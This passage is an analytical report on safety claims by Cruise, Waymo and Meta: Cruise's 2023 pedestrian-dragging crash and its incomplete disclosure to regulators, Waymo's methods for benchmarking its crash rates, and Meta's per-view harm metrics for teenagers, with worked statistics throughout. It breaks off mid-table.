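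In October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency put the number of affected vehicles at about 1,000 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

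## Cruise's driverless taxis

Cruise offered driverless rides in San Francisco four years before Tesla's robotaxis appeared in Austin. General Motors (GM) owned about 79% of the company. Cruise began charging fares in June 2022, and in 2023 it published figures showing that its cars had far fewer collisions than human drivers. That October, one of its taxis dragged an injured woman along a street, and Cruise did not volunteer this to the press or its regulators.

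### The first million miles

Cruise reported that by February 2023 its cars had driven a million miles with nobody inside to take over, almost all of them in San Francisco. The company claimed 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable environment, 92% fewer in which its car was the main contributor, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. On 27 September, five days before the crash, Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023) raised these figures to 65%, 94% and 74%.

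The new percentages came from a better estimate of how often people crash. The University of Michigan's transportation research institute (UMTRI, 2023), working with GM and Virginia Tech, studied ride-hail drivers in the part of San Francisco where Cruise first planned to operate. Instruments in the drivers' cars recorded 5.6 million miles of driving between 2016 and 2018 and captured minor bumps that never reach police records. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* gives the resulting human crash rates, which readers can use to estimate how many collisions Cruise counted against itself.

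| Type of collision | Human rate per million miles | Claimed reduction | Implied Cruise collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.9 | 65% | 23 |
| Driver or car the main contributor | 32.45 | 94% | 2 |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 11.76 | 74% | 3 |

Cruise's report mentions 36 collisions, so the comparison seems to omit about 13. The company said it had adjusted for light contacts that its sensors detect but human drivers would not report. Such an adjustment is reasonable, but outsiders had to trust Cruise to make it fairly.

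Three collisions is a small count, but its 95% confidence interval, 0.6 to 8.8, is entirely below the 11.76 expected at the human rate. If that rate is right, the true reduction in risky collisions was between 25% and 95%. The human rate is the less reliable part of the comparison.

Cruise developed the statistical model behind the figure of 64.9. The study had two overlapping fleets, one with 36.2 recorded crashes per million miles and the other with 50.5, and the combined estimate is higher than both. This can be legitimate because each method of recording crashes can miss some. Suppose one method finds 60 crashes, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second method found half of the first method's crashes, so it probably found half of all crashes, which makes the total about 100. But if the researchers fail to recognize ten of the matches, only 20 crashes appear on both lists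 and the estimate rises to 150. Chen and Shladover suspect that the study double-counted some crashes in this way (*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, 2024).

Cruise's claim that its cars were mainly responsible for 94% fewer collisions than human drivers is even weaker. The company assumed that human drivers are mainly responsible for half of their crashes, but judged its own cars' responsibility case by case. In the 2020 Uber records from San Francisco that Chen and Shladover examined, the Uber driver was mainly responsible for 23% of crashes, and responsibility was undetermined in another 22%.

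The records for Uber's drivers show 15.5 crashes per million miles, less than a quarter of the rate in Cruise's benchmark. Chen and Shladover used data that companies had filed with regulators to calculate 58.6 crashes per million miles for Cruise's free driverless rides and 63.9 for its paid ones. On these figures, Cruise's cars crashed about four times as often per mile as Uber's drivers.

That comparison is probably too harsh. Driverless companies must report every crash, while Uber drivers may not report minor ones. Chen and Shladover also counted only 727,000 driverless miles for Cruise up to August 2023, although Cruise said it had passed a million by February. If their crash counts cover driving that the mileage leaves out, the true crash rate is lower. They concluded that the samples were too small to show whether driverless cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

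Cruise had reasonable evidence for the narrow claim that its cars had fewer collisions than one estimate for ride-hail drivers. But it told the public that its cars had "outperformed the average human driver in San Francisco by a large margin". Chen and Shladover point out that ride-hail drivers are younger than the average driver, more often male and on the road for longer hours, all of which raises their risk.

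### What a million miles could show

A million miles was enough to estimate how often Cruise's cars had collisions of any kind, but not to estimate the rates of rarer events. The cars had 36 collisions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 50 per million miles.

Cruise reported that none of its moving cars had hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Five such people had touched a Cruise car, but each time the car was stationary. By the rule of three, the true rate of such collisions could still have been about 3 per million miles. Uber's drivers had 135 crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or scooter riders in 139 million miles, or 0.97 per million. If Cruise's cars were exactly as dangerous to these people as Uber's drivers, the chance of a million miles without a single such crash would be

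e^(−0.97) ≈ 0.38

A clean record was therefore weak evidence that the cars were any safer for pedestrians. Supporting a claim about deaths would require hundreds of times as many miles of driving.

The rule also assumes that the system being tested stays the same. Cruise had made fourteen major software releases since its first driverless ride, so no single version had driven the whole million miles. Cruise conceded that its record was still gaining statistical power, but in the next sentence called it "compelling evidence" that driverless cars were making roads safer.

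### Warnings before the crash

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, let Cruise expand its service. A week later a Cruise taxi drove through a green light into the path of a fire engine that had its lights and siren on. The state's DMV responded by limiting the number of taxis Cruise could run. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reports that city emergency crews had already made dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and getting in their way.

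Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, helped when a car's software sent a request. They did not steer the cars or watch them continuously. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that staff stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles, while Cruise's chief executive said the cars received remote help for 2% to 4% of driving time. The Intercept reported that month on internal documents showing that Cruise knew its cars had trouble recognizing children in some situations. Cruise replied that it gave children the highest safety priority.

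### The crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used an investigation by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired, to reconstruct what happened next. Times are in seconds before or after the taxi hit her.

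| Time | Event | Taxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crossing, in the taxi's lane | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic makes her stop in the Nissan's lane | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software orders the taxi to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
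| 0 | The taxi hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | The taxi pulls forward with her underneath | up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Most people need up to 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard, about twice the time available once she landed in front of the taxi. A computer can react faster. At 18.4 mph, or 27 feet per second, stopping within 21.5 feet requires a deceleration of

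27² / (2 × 21.5) ≈ 17 feet per second squared

This is about half the acceleration of gravity, which a car's brakes can achieve on a dry road. Koopman argues that the taxi could have avoided her by braking at once, though he accepts that some delay may be unavoidable. His argument about the preceding seconds is stronger. The taxi sped up while she was walking across its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crossing. The software had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide.

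Nobody defends what the taxi did after it stopped. The software used an object's last tracked position to work out which part of the car had hit it. The woman was on the ground, so close to the car that its laser sensors detected only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the impact as a side collision. The taxi was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept the software from detecting this.

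A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not recognize them. The taxi stopped only because a wheel was spinning against her body, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise it might have kept driving for up to 100 feet. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

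### What Cruise knew and what it told the press

Most of what is known about Cruise's response comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

Some contractors saw or heard signs of the dragging that night. One at the scene photographed a trail of blood, and notes from later interviews suggest that remote staff had heard bumps and seen the taxi pulling over. The first message known to have reached Cruise's wider staff came at 3:45 a.m., when an engineer wrote in a company chat channel that the taxi had driven on after stopping. Asked whether the woman had been underneath, he replied, "I believe so". More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed, and at 6:28 someone posted a 45-second video of it in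 the channel.

By then Cruise was trying to counter news reports that blamed its taxi and left out the Nissan. It had prepared to tell journalists that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", although the stop had lasted only about a twentieth of a second. At 6:45 a.m. senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to correct Cruise's published account. Staff kept giving journalists the "complete stop" account into the afternoon, along with a video that ended before the dragging. One employee wrote that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". When a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging two days later, Cruise chose not to answer.

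The line was probably an honest mistake when Cruise's staff drafted it soon after midnight. After the morning meetings, the company had evidence that the line was misleading but kept using it.

### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise briefed officials on 3 October by playing them the 45-second video and waiting for questions. Employees described this as letting the video speak for itself. Some of the times below come from the chronology in Luu's notes on the report.

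| Audience | Briefing | What Cruise showed or said | When officials got the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | 10:05 a.m. | Played the video over a poor connection; did not raise the dragging | At the briefing, with interruptions |
| NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator | 10:30 a.m. | The video cut out before the taxi moved again; did not raise the dragging | 1:40 p.m. that day |
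| DMV | 11:30 a.m. | Disputed; did not raise the dragging | 13 October |
| CPUC | About 12:30 p.m. | Described the crash by telephone without the dragging | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | 3:30 p.m. | Played the video several times and confirmed the dragging when asked | At the briefing |

Before the NHTSA meeting, an employee's notes recorded a company lawyer's view that the taxi's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly". During the meeting, someone said that a car should never drive on while a person is trapped beneath it. Participants disagree about whether Cruise's engineer or an NHTSA official said it first. The remark probably referred to the rescue, but no one from Cruise said that the taxi had in fact moved.

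The DMV says that the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended recalled playing the full version, but one agreed with the DMV, and an examination of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. Cruise and the CPUC disagree about whether Cruise offered to show the video at all. Cruise agrees that it did not tell either agency about the dragging that day, so neither dispute matters much to the question of disclosure.

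Companies must also send NHTSA written reports of such crashes, covering what happened afterwards. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging. Neither the first report, on 3 October, nor the update a week later mentioned it. Cruise added it in early November, after GM urged a fuller account.

On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the taxis off the road until they could fix the fault. The chief executive and chief operating officer refused, citing the cars' overall safety record, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". But a good overall record gave no reason to expect that the next person trapped under a taxi would be safe from the same fault.

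### The law firm's finding and its critics

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence "does not establish" that employees meant to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise would hardly have sent NHTSA the full video within hours, or shown it to city officials who could easily have told the DMV, if it had planned to hide the dragging.

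The lack of proof that employees intended to deceive does not establish that they were candid. The report also records second-hand accounts that an employee was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and one witness remembered the words "we dodged a bullet". The firm did not interview the regulators. Several contractors who had been at the scene declined to talk or did not reply, some of them after Cruise had laid them off.

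The law firm's clients were Cruise and GM. Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes none of GM's, even though GM pushed for the corrected NHTSA report. He also criticizes the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis, which conceal even the number of cameras on the car. He thinks Cruise clearly misled the public and that at some point this "became intentional". The law firm's evidence about the press statements supports him, and its finding on intent covers only Cruise's dealings with regulators.

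### Penalties and the end of the service

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the taxi's behaviour after the collision and Cruise's failure to disclose it. The same day Cruise published an account of the crash that finally mentioned the dragging. In it, Cruise also said it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video. The CPUC objected that Cruise had made it wait 15 days for the full facts.

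Cruise halted driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles for a software change that would have kept the taxi still after the collision. The chief executive and other senior leaders left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. According to Koopman, the injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle its case but paid $112,500. In September 2024 it agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA over the incomplete crash reports. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that let it avoid trial if it met the conditions. The admission went further than Quinn Emanuel's explanation, which attributed the omission to poor oversight and a misreading of the reporting rules. In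 December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved Cruise's technical work into its own driver-assistance programme.

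## Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Cruise, its rival in San Francisco, withheld the worst facts about its most serious crash. Waymo publishes its mileage, a list of its crashes and the figures for human drivers that it compares them with, so outsiders can redo most of its calculations.

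### What Waymo claims

Waymo says on its safety page that its system is "already making roads safer in the places where we currently operate". The figures cover 271.3 million miles with no human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The first column of figures below shows how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Some of the counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

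| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% |

In a post on 24 September 2026, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. That number is 1,024 minus 183, on the assumption that each avoided crash would have injured at least one person.

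### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo starts with the crash reports that driverless car companies must file with NHTSA. It counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone inside or outside the taxi. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the taxi, because police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that made no contact. The figures would therefore omit a collision between two other cars that a taxi caused without touching either.

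The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Crashes are more common in dense areas, so Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each county where its taxis drive most. This produces a human rate for each city, such as 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Multiplying each rate by Waymo's mileage, in millions, gives the expected total for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

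1.95 × 92.1 + 6.71 × 82.4 + 2.49 × 67.1 + 3.25 × 21.1 + 6.44 × 8.6 ≈ 1,024

Tesla's comparison with the average American vehicle did no such matching.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has been in a crash after 100. Waymo's figures record how often one of its own cars is in a crash, so they should be compared with the rate per vehicle. Comparing them with the number of crashes per mile would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

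Waymo then adjusts the human injury rate for unreported crashes. It uses the NHTSA estimate, which Tesla also cites, that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and divides the human rate by 0.68. Without this step, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Some correction is fair, because Waymo has to report even minor alleged injuries. But about 330 of the 841 people in the September post are included only because of a national estimate that, as Waymo acknowledges, may not fit its cities. Even if the benchmark is exactly right, chance variation in the 183 observed crashes means the number avoided could be anywhere from about 810 to 870. 841 is therefore a best estimate, and it is wrong to say "at least 841."

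The airbag figures need no such correction, and Waymo doesn't apply one to serious injuries either. Although there were only three serious-injury crashes, compared with 58 expected, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is still 85% to 99%.

Waymo publishes its mileage, crash list, benchmark comparisons and geographic weights as downloadable files. The crash list includes NHTSA's report numbers, so researchers can look up each crash and dispute Waymo's classification.

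### Studies by Waymo, Swiss Re and the insurers' institute

Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. Their first comparison covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than with human drivers, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in injury-causing collisions between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). No type of crash was significantly more common than with human drivers.

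The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability insurance claims. A liability claim alleges that the insured party was responsible, so these claims partly reflect fault, which the crash counts don't. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a second study covered 25.3 million miles and found reductions of 88% for property damage and 92% for injuries. Against recent cars with modern safety features, a comparison missing from Tesla's figures, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The work isn't fully independent, despite Swiss Re's involvement, because four of the second study's six authors had also written Waymo's 7.1-million-mile paper.

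The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by filtering the driverless crashes rather than raising the human figures. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless technology from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's taxis had 64 crashes that they judged reportable in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That rate, 1.28 per million miles, was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

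The IIHS study also found that in two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another vehicle twice. This may explain why rear-end collisions make up almost half of the injury crashes on Waymo's safety page, where they show one of the smallest reductions, 48%.

In San Francisco, however, the IIHS reduction was only 35%, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Part of the gap exists because the IIHS figure includes crashes that hurt nobody. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues' rates imply a reduction of about 76%, though this is based on only five Waymo crashes. Geography probably explains much of the rest. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including places the taxis didn't go, such as Oakland, whereas Waymo's benchmark concentrates on the busy streets where its taxis drive.

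Waymo's choice of human injury rate is the more sensible one, but it greatly affects the estimated reduction in injury crashes. Its rate for San Francisco is more than three times the IIHS rate even without the correction for unreported crashes, and the city accounts for over half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes. Using the IIHS rate with the same correction would lower the estimated reduction in San Francisco from 90% to about 64%, which would still put Waymo well ahead of human drivers.

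### The critics' case

Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026). Another obvious complaint is that Waymo wrote most of the studies itself. The company answers that its methods have passed peer review and its data are public. This addresses doubts about the arithmetic, but nobody outside Waymo can check the mileage. Companies don't have to report their driverless miles, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes them, so IIHS had to use Waymo's numbers too. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. Its results fit Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell most, but they can't show how large the overall reduction is.

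The human average is also easy to beat, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it is measuring its effect on roads as they are. That comparison can show whether the taxis reduce harm, but not whether they drive as well as a sober, attentive person. Professional drivers would be a harder test. Chen and Shladover found 14.1 crashes per million miles in Waymo's early driverless service in San Francisco, only slightly fewer than the 15.5 for Uber drivers. But the Waymo figure is based on only about a million miles, and the difference in reporting that made this comparison too harsh on Cruise also applies to Waymo. Waymo says that no public data allow a comparison with ride-hail drivers across a wide range of crash outcomes.

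According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the taxis keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's location weighting partly addresses this, but human drivers in the same district may use faster streets. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. The weighting also doesn't account for time of day, which could work against Waymo if its taxis do more of their driving late at night, when crash rates are higher.

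Finally, a taxi on its way to pick someone up has no one inside who could be injured. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty. If those crashes had caused injuries as often as the ones with passengers, the reduction in crashes with known or possible injuries would fall from about 75% to 66%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is convincing evidence that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes.

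### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference. The research institute RAND had warned of this problem in 2016. The United States had 32,719 road deaths in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier takes this many miles without a death:

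3.0 / 1.09 ≈ 2.75 hundred million

This is the figure of 275 million miles that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from RAND's study.

By June 2026 Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of that distance, a gap it can cover in a week or two. But that distance is enough only if there are no deaths, and each death raises the required mileage. Waymo's page lists three crashes in a category that combines deaths and serious injuries, but doesn't show how many were fatal.

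The national death rate is also a poor match for a city taxi. In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle separately, as Waymo does. The table gives the mileage needed under each benchmark.

| Fatal crashes | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
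|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Waymo could have claimed a fatal crash rate no worse than that of local human drivers if its taxis had been in no more than one fatal crash by June, but not if they had been in two or three. Showing that the taxis are at most half as deadly would take twice the mileage for the same number of fatal crashes. Waymo also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how realistic the simulation is.

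### School buses and other failures

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo taxi driving around a stopped bus. A software fault could let a taxi slow or stop for a bus and then pass it anyway, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

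Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating every affected car by 17 November 2025. It filed a formal recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions in the filing.

The update did not end the violations. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update was adequate. The agency said "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after the update, but it has not published the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) gives schools' counts of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

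The update may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with 171 million in all the years before, and people had started looking for violations. But the later incidents do show that the update did not fully fix the problem. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. This is weak evidence that the problem is gone, because a citation requires someone to catch the violation, and schools close for much of the summer.

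The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The board investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers.

In three more serious crashes in the summer of 2026, another vehicle hit someone first:

- In Los Angeles in July, a car hit a pedestrian, then swerved across the road into a Waymo. The crash left a woman critically injured, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), which relied on Waymo for the sequence of events.
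- In Miami Beach the same month, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. This account is also Waymo's, from its federal report, which appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.
- In Dallas in August, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, and he died, according to Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*.

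Nothing in these accounts suggests that the taxis caused the crashes. The crashes happened after the period Waymo's figures cover, and Dallas and Miami Beach are not among its five cities.

Other failures never appear in crash statistics. After a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, an empty Waymo blocked the road until a deputy constable got in and drove it away (DeLatte (2026), in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*).

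### What an average can hide

The school bus violations don't refute Waymo's claim to have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. No child was hurt in the incidents in the recall filing, and even a few such injuries would barely change the total. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, one of them beside a stopped school bus. These numbers are invented. A system avoids 82% of the other crashes but is 20 times as dangerous as people around school buses. Its total is

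0.18 × 999 + 20 × 1 ≈ 200

The overall reduction is still 80%, so the average gives almost no warning of the danger to children.

Waymo argues on its safety page that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars could not handle many of the challenging situations that people face. This reasoning holds for common dangers, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but not for rare ones or for illegal manoeuvres that usually end without a crash.

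Elsewhere on the page, Waymo says that the crash comparison can't establish whether the taxis are safe enough, and that it decides this through a separate internal review before each software release. The school bus incidents are therefore evidence about that review, which approved software that let taxis pass stopped buses and then a repair that did not fully work. To judge the repair, outsiders would need to know how many stopped school buses the taxis met before and after it, and how many they passed. Waymo's downloadable files cover miles and crashes, but not encounters with school buses.

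## Meta's statements about the safety of its feeds

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, measures harm as the share of post views that are of posts breaking its rules. That share can be tiny even if many people see harmful material every week. Instagram's own researchers found in 2021 that about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 had received an unwanted sexual advance on the platform in the past seven days. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements about safety.

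### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system decides which posts or accounts a user sees, and in what order. A model trained on people's past behaviour predicts how the user will react to each candidate, for example by liking it or commenting on it. The system multiplies each predicted chance by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(complaint) + …

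The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. The model learns the chances (P) from data, but people at the company choose the weights (w). The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |
| A stranger's insulting rant | 5% | 10% | 4% |

If a like is worth 1 and a comment 5, the photo scores 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.30 and the rant scores 0.05 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.55, so the rant comes first. If the company also subtracts 10 times the chance of a complaint, the photo scores 0.29 and the rant 0.15, so the photo comes first. The first formula spreads insults, even if nobody at the company wants that, because insults draw comments.

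The judge's ruling in the New Mexico case, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), draws on testimony by Arvind Narayanan, an expert on feed algorithms. He testified that Meta's systems maximize engagement, meaning reactions and time spent, for teenagers as well as adults. He said Meta could instead give more weight to safety or ask users more often what they value.

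An internal Meta presentation from June 2023 stated that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms" and that teenagers had worse "integrity experiences" than adults, meaning roughly that they encountered more abuse and other harmful material. These two statements alone don't establish that the ranking caused the worse experiences, because teenagers also differ from adults in whom they talk to and what they post.

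### What Meta told the public

*Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (Lee, 2026) reports that the jury considered whether users had been misled by specific statements about safety from Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Instagram head Adam Mosseri, and Meta global head of safety Antigone Davis. Jurors also worked through a checklist of what prosecutors accused Meta of failing to disclose, including its trouble enforcing the ban on users under 13, how common content about teen suicide was, and the role of algorithms in promoting sensational or harmful content.

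Meta's numerical assurances appear in its Community Standards Enforcement Reports, which give the "prevalence" of content that breaks its rules. Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant at Instagram for two years. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a Senate subcommittee that Meta responded to reports of harm by talking about prevalence "as if that was the only relevant issue".

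### Harm per view and harm per person

Suppose that 0.05% of views are of harmful posts, or one in 2,000, and that a teenager sees 500 items a week. If harmful posts are spread evenly, the chance of seeing at least one in a week is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^500 ≈ 22%

Over four weeks, or 2,000 items, it is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^2,000 ≈ 63%

A company can therefore truthfully report that 99.95% of views are harmless while most of its users see something harmful every month. The rate per view is useful for judging how well the company keeps such posts out of its feeds, but a parent who wants to know what a child is likely to see needs the rate per person.

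Harmful posts are unlikely to be spread evenly, because a recommender shows people more of what they have reacted to before. If all the harmful views in this example went to 1% of users, each of them would see 25 harmful posts a week and everyone else would see none, but prevalence would still be 0.05%. Outsiders could not distinguish this from an even spread unless Meta published how harmful views are distributed among users, especially teenagers.

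Prevalence also depends on what the company counts as harmful. In an email included in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Bejar, 2023), Bejar wrote that when his 16-year-old daughter posted about cars on Instagram, someone told her to get back to the kitchen. The comment upset her deeply but was far from breaking the rules, so it would not count toward prevalence. Bejar's notes also describe Facebook research from 2018 in which users rated borderline content just as harmful as content that broke the rules. Meta thus had evidence years before the trial that prevalence missed much of what its users found harmful.

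Nathaniel Lubin, another expert witness, objected that the enforcement reports measure Meta's performance against its own ability to detect problems. This criticism is strongest for counts of posts that Meta has found and removed. If people checked a random sample of views to estimate prevalence, the estimate would not depend on what the detection software catches, though it would still depend on Meta's rules.

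### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Instagram's Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey asked a random sample of users in June and July 2021 about 22 kinds of bad experience. An internal Instagram report (2024), which became public through a court filing, describes the survey. Each person got five of the 22 questions, chosen at random, and could answer "yes, during the last 7 days", "yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "no". The middle option discourages people from reporting older events as recent ones.

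In the survey, 51.6% of respondents reported having at least one of the five experiences in the past week. Bejar emailed this result to Zuckerberg on 5 October 2021 as the share of users with "a bad or harmful experience". His wording made the result sound worse than it was, because the 22 experiences included seeing too many ads, the app crashing and too few people seeing one's posts.

On the other hand, the figure covers only five questions per person. If the experiences were independent of each other, the share with at least one of all 22 would be about

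1 − 0.484^(22/5) ≈ 96%

The true share was probably lower, because someone who has one bad experience is more likely to have others. But a measure that might include nearly everyone is a poor guide to serious harm, so the results for particular experiences matter more.

Bejar's email gave three such results for users aged 13 to 15. All three were too high because, as he later explained, they were percentages of the teenagers who had reported some bad experience, not of all teenagers surveyed. According to the survey report, 54.1% of this age group had at least one bad experience, so multiplying each result by 0.541 should roughly correct the error. The last two columns show the report's results for girls and boys where it gives them.

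| In the past 7 days, ages 13–15 | Bejar's email | Corrected | Girls | Boys |
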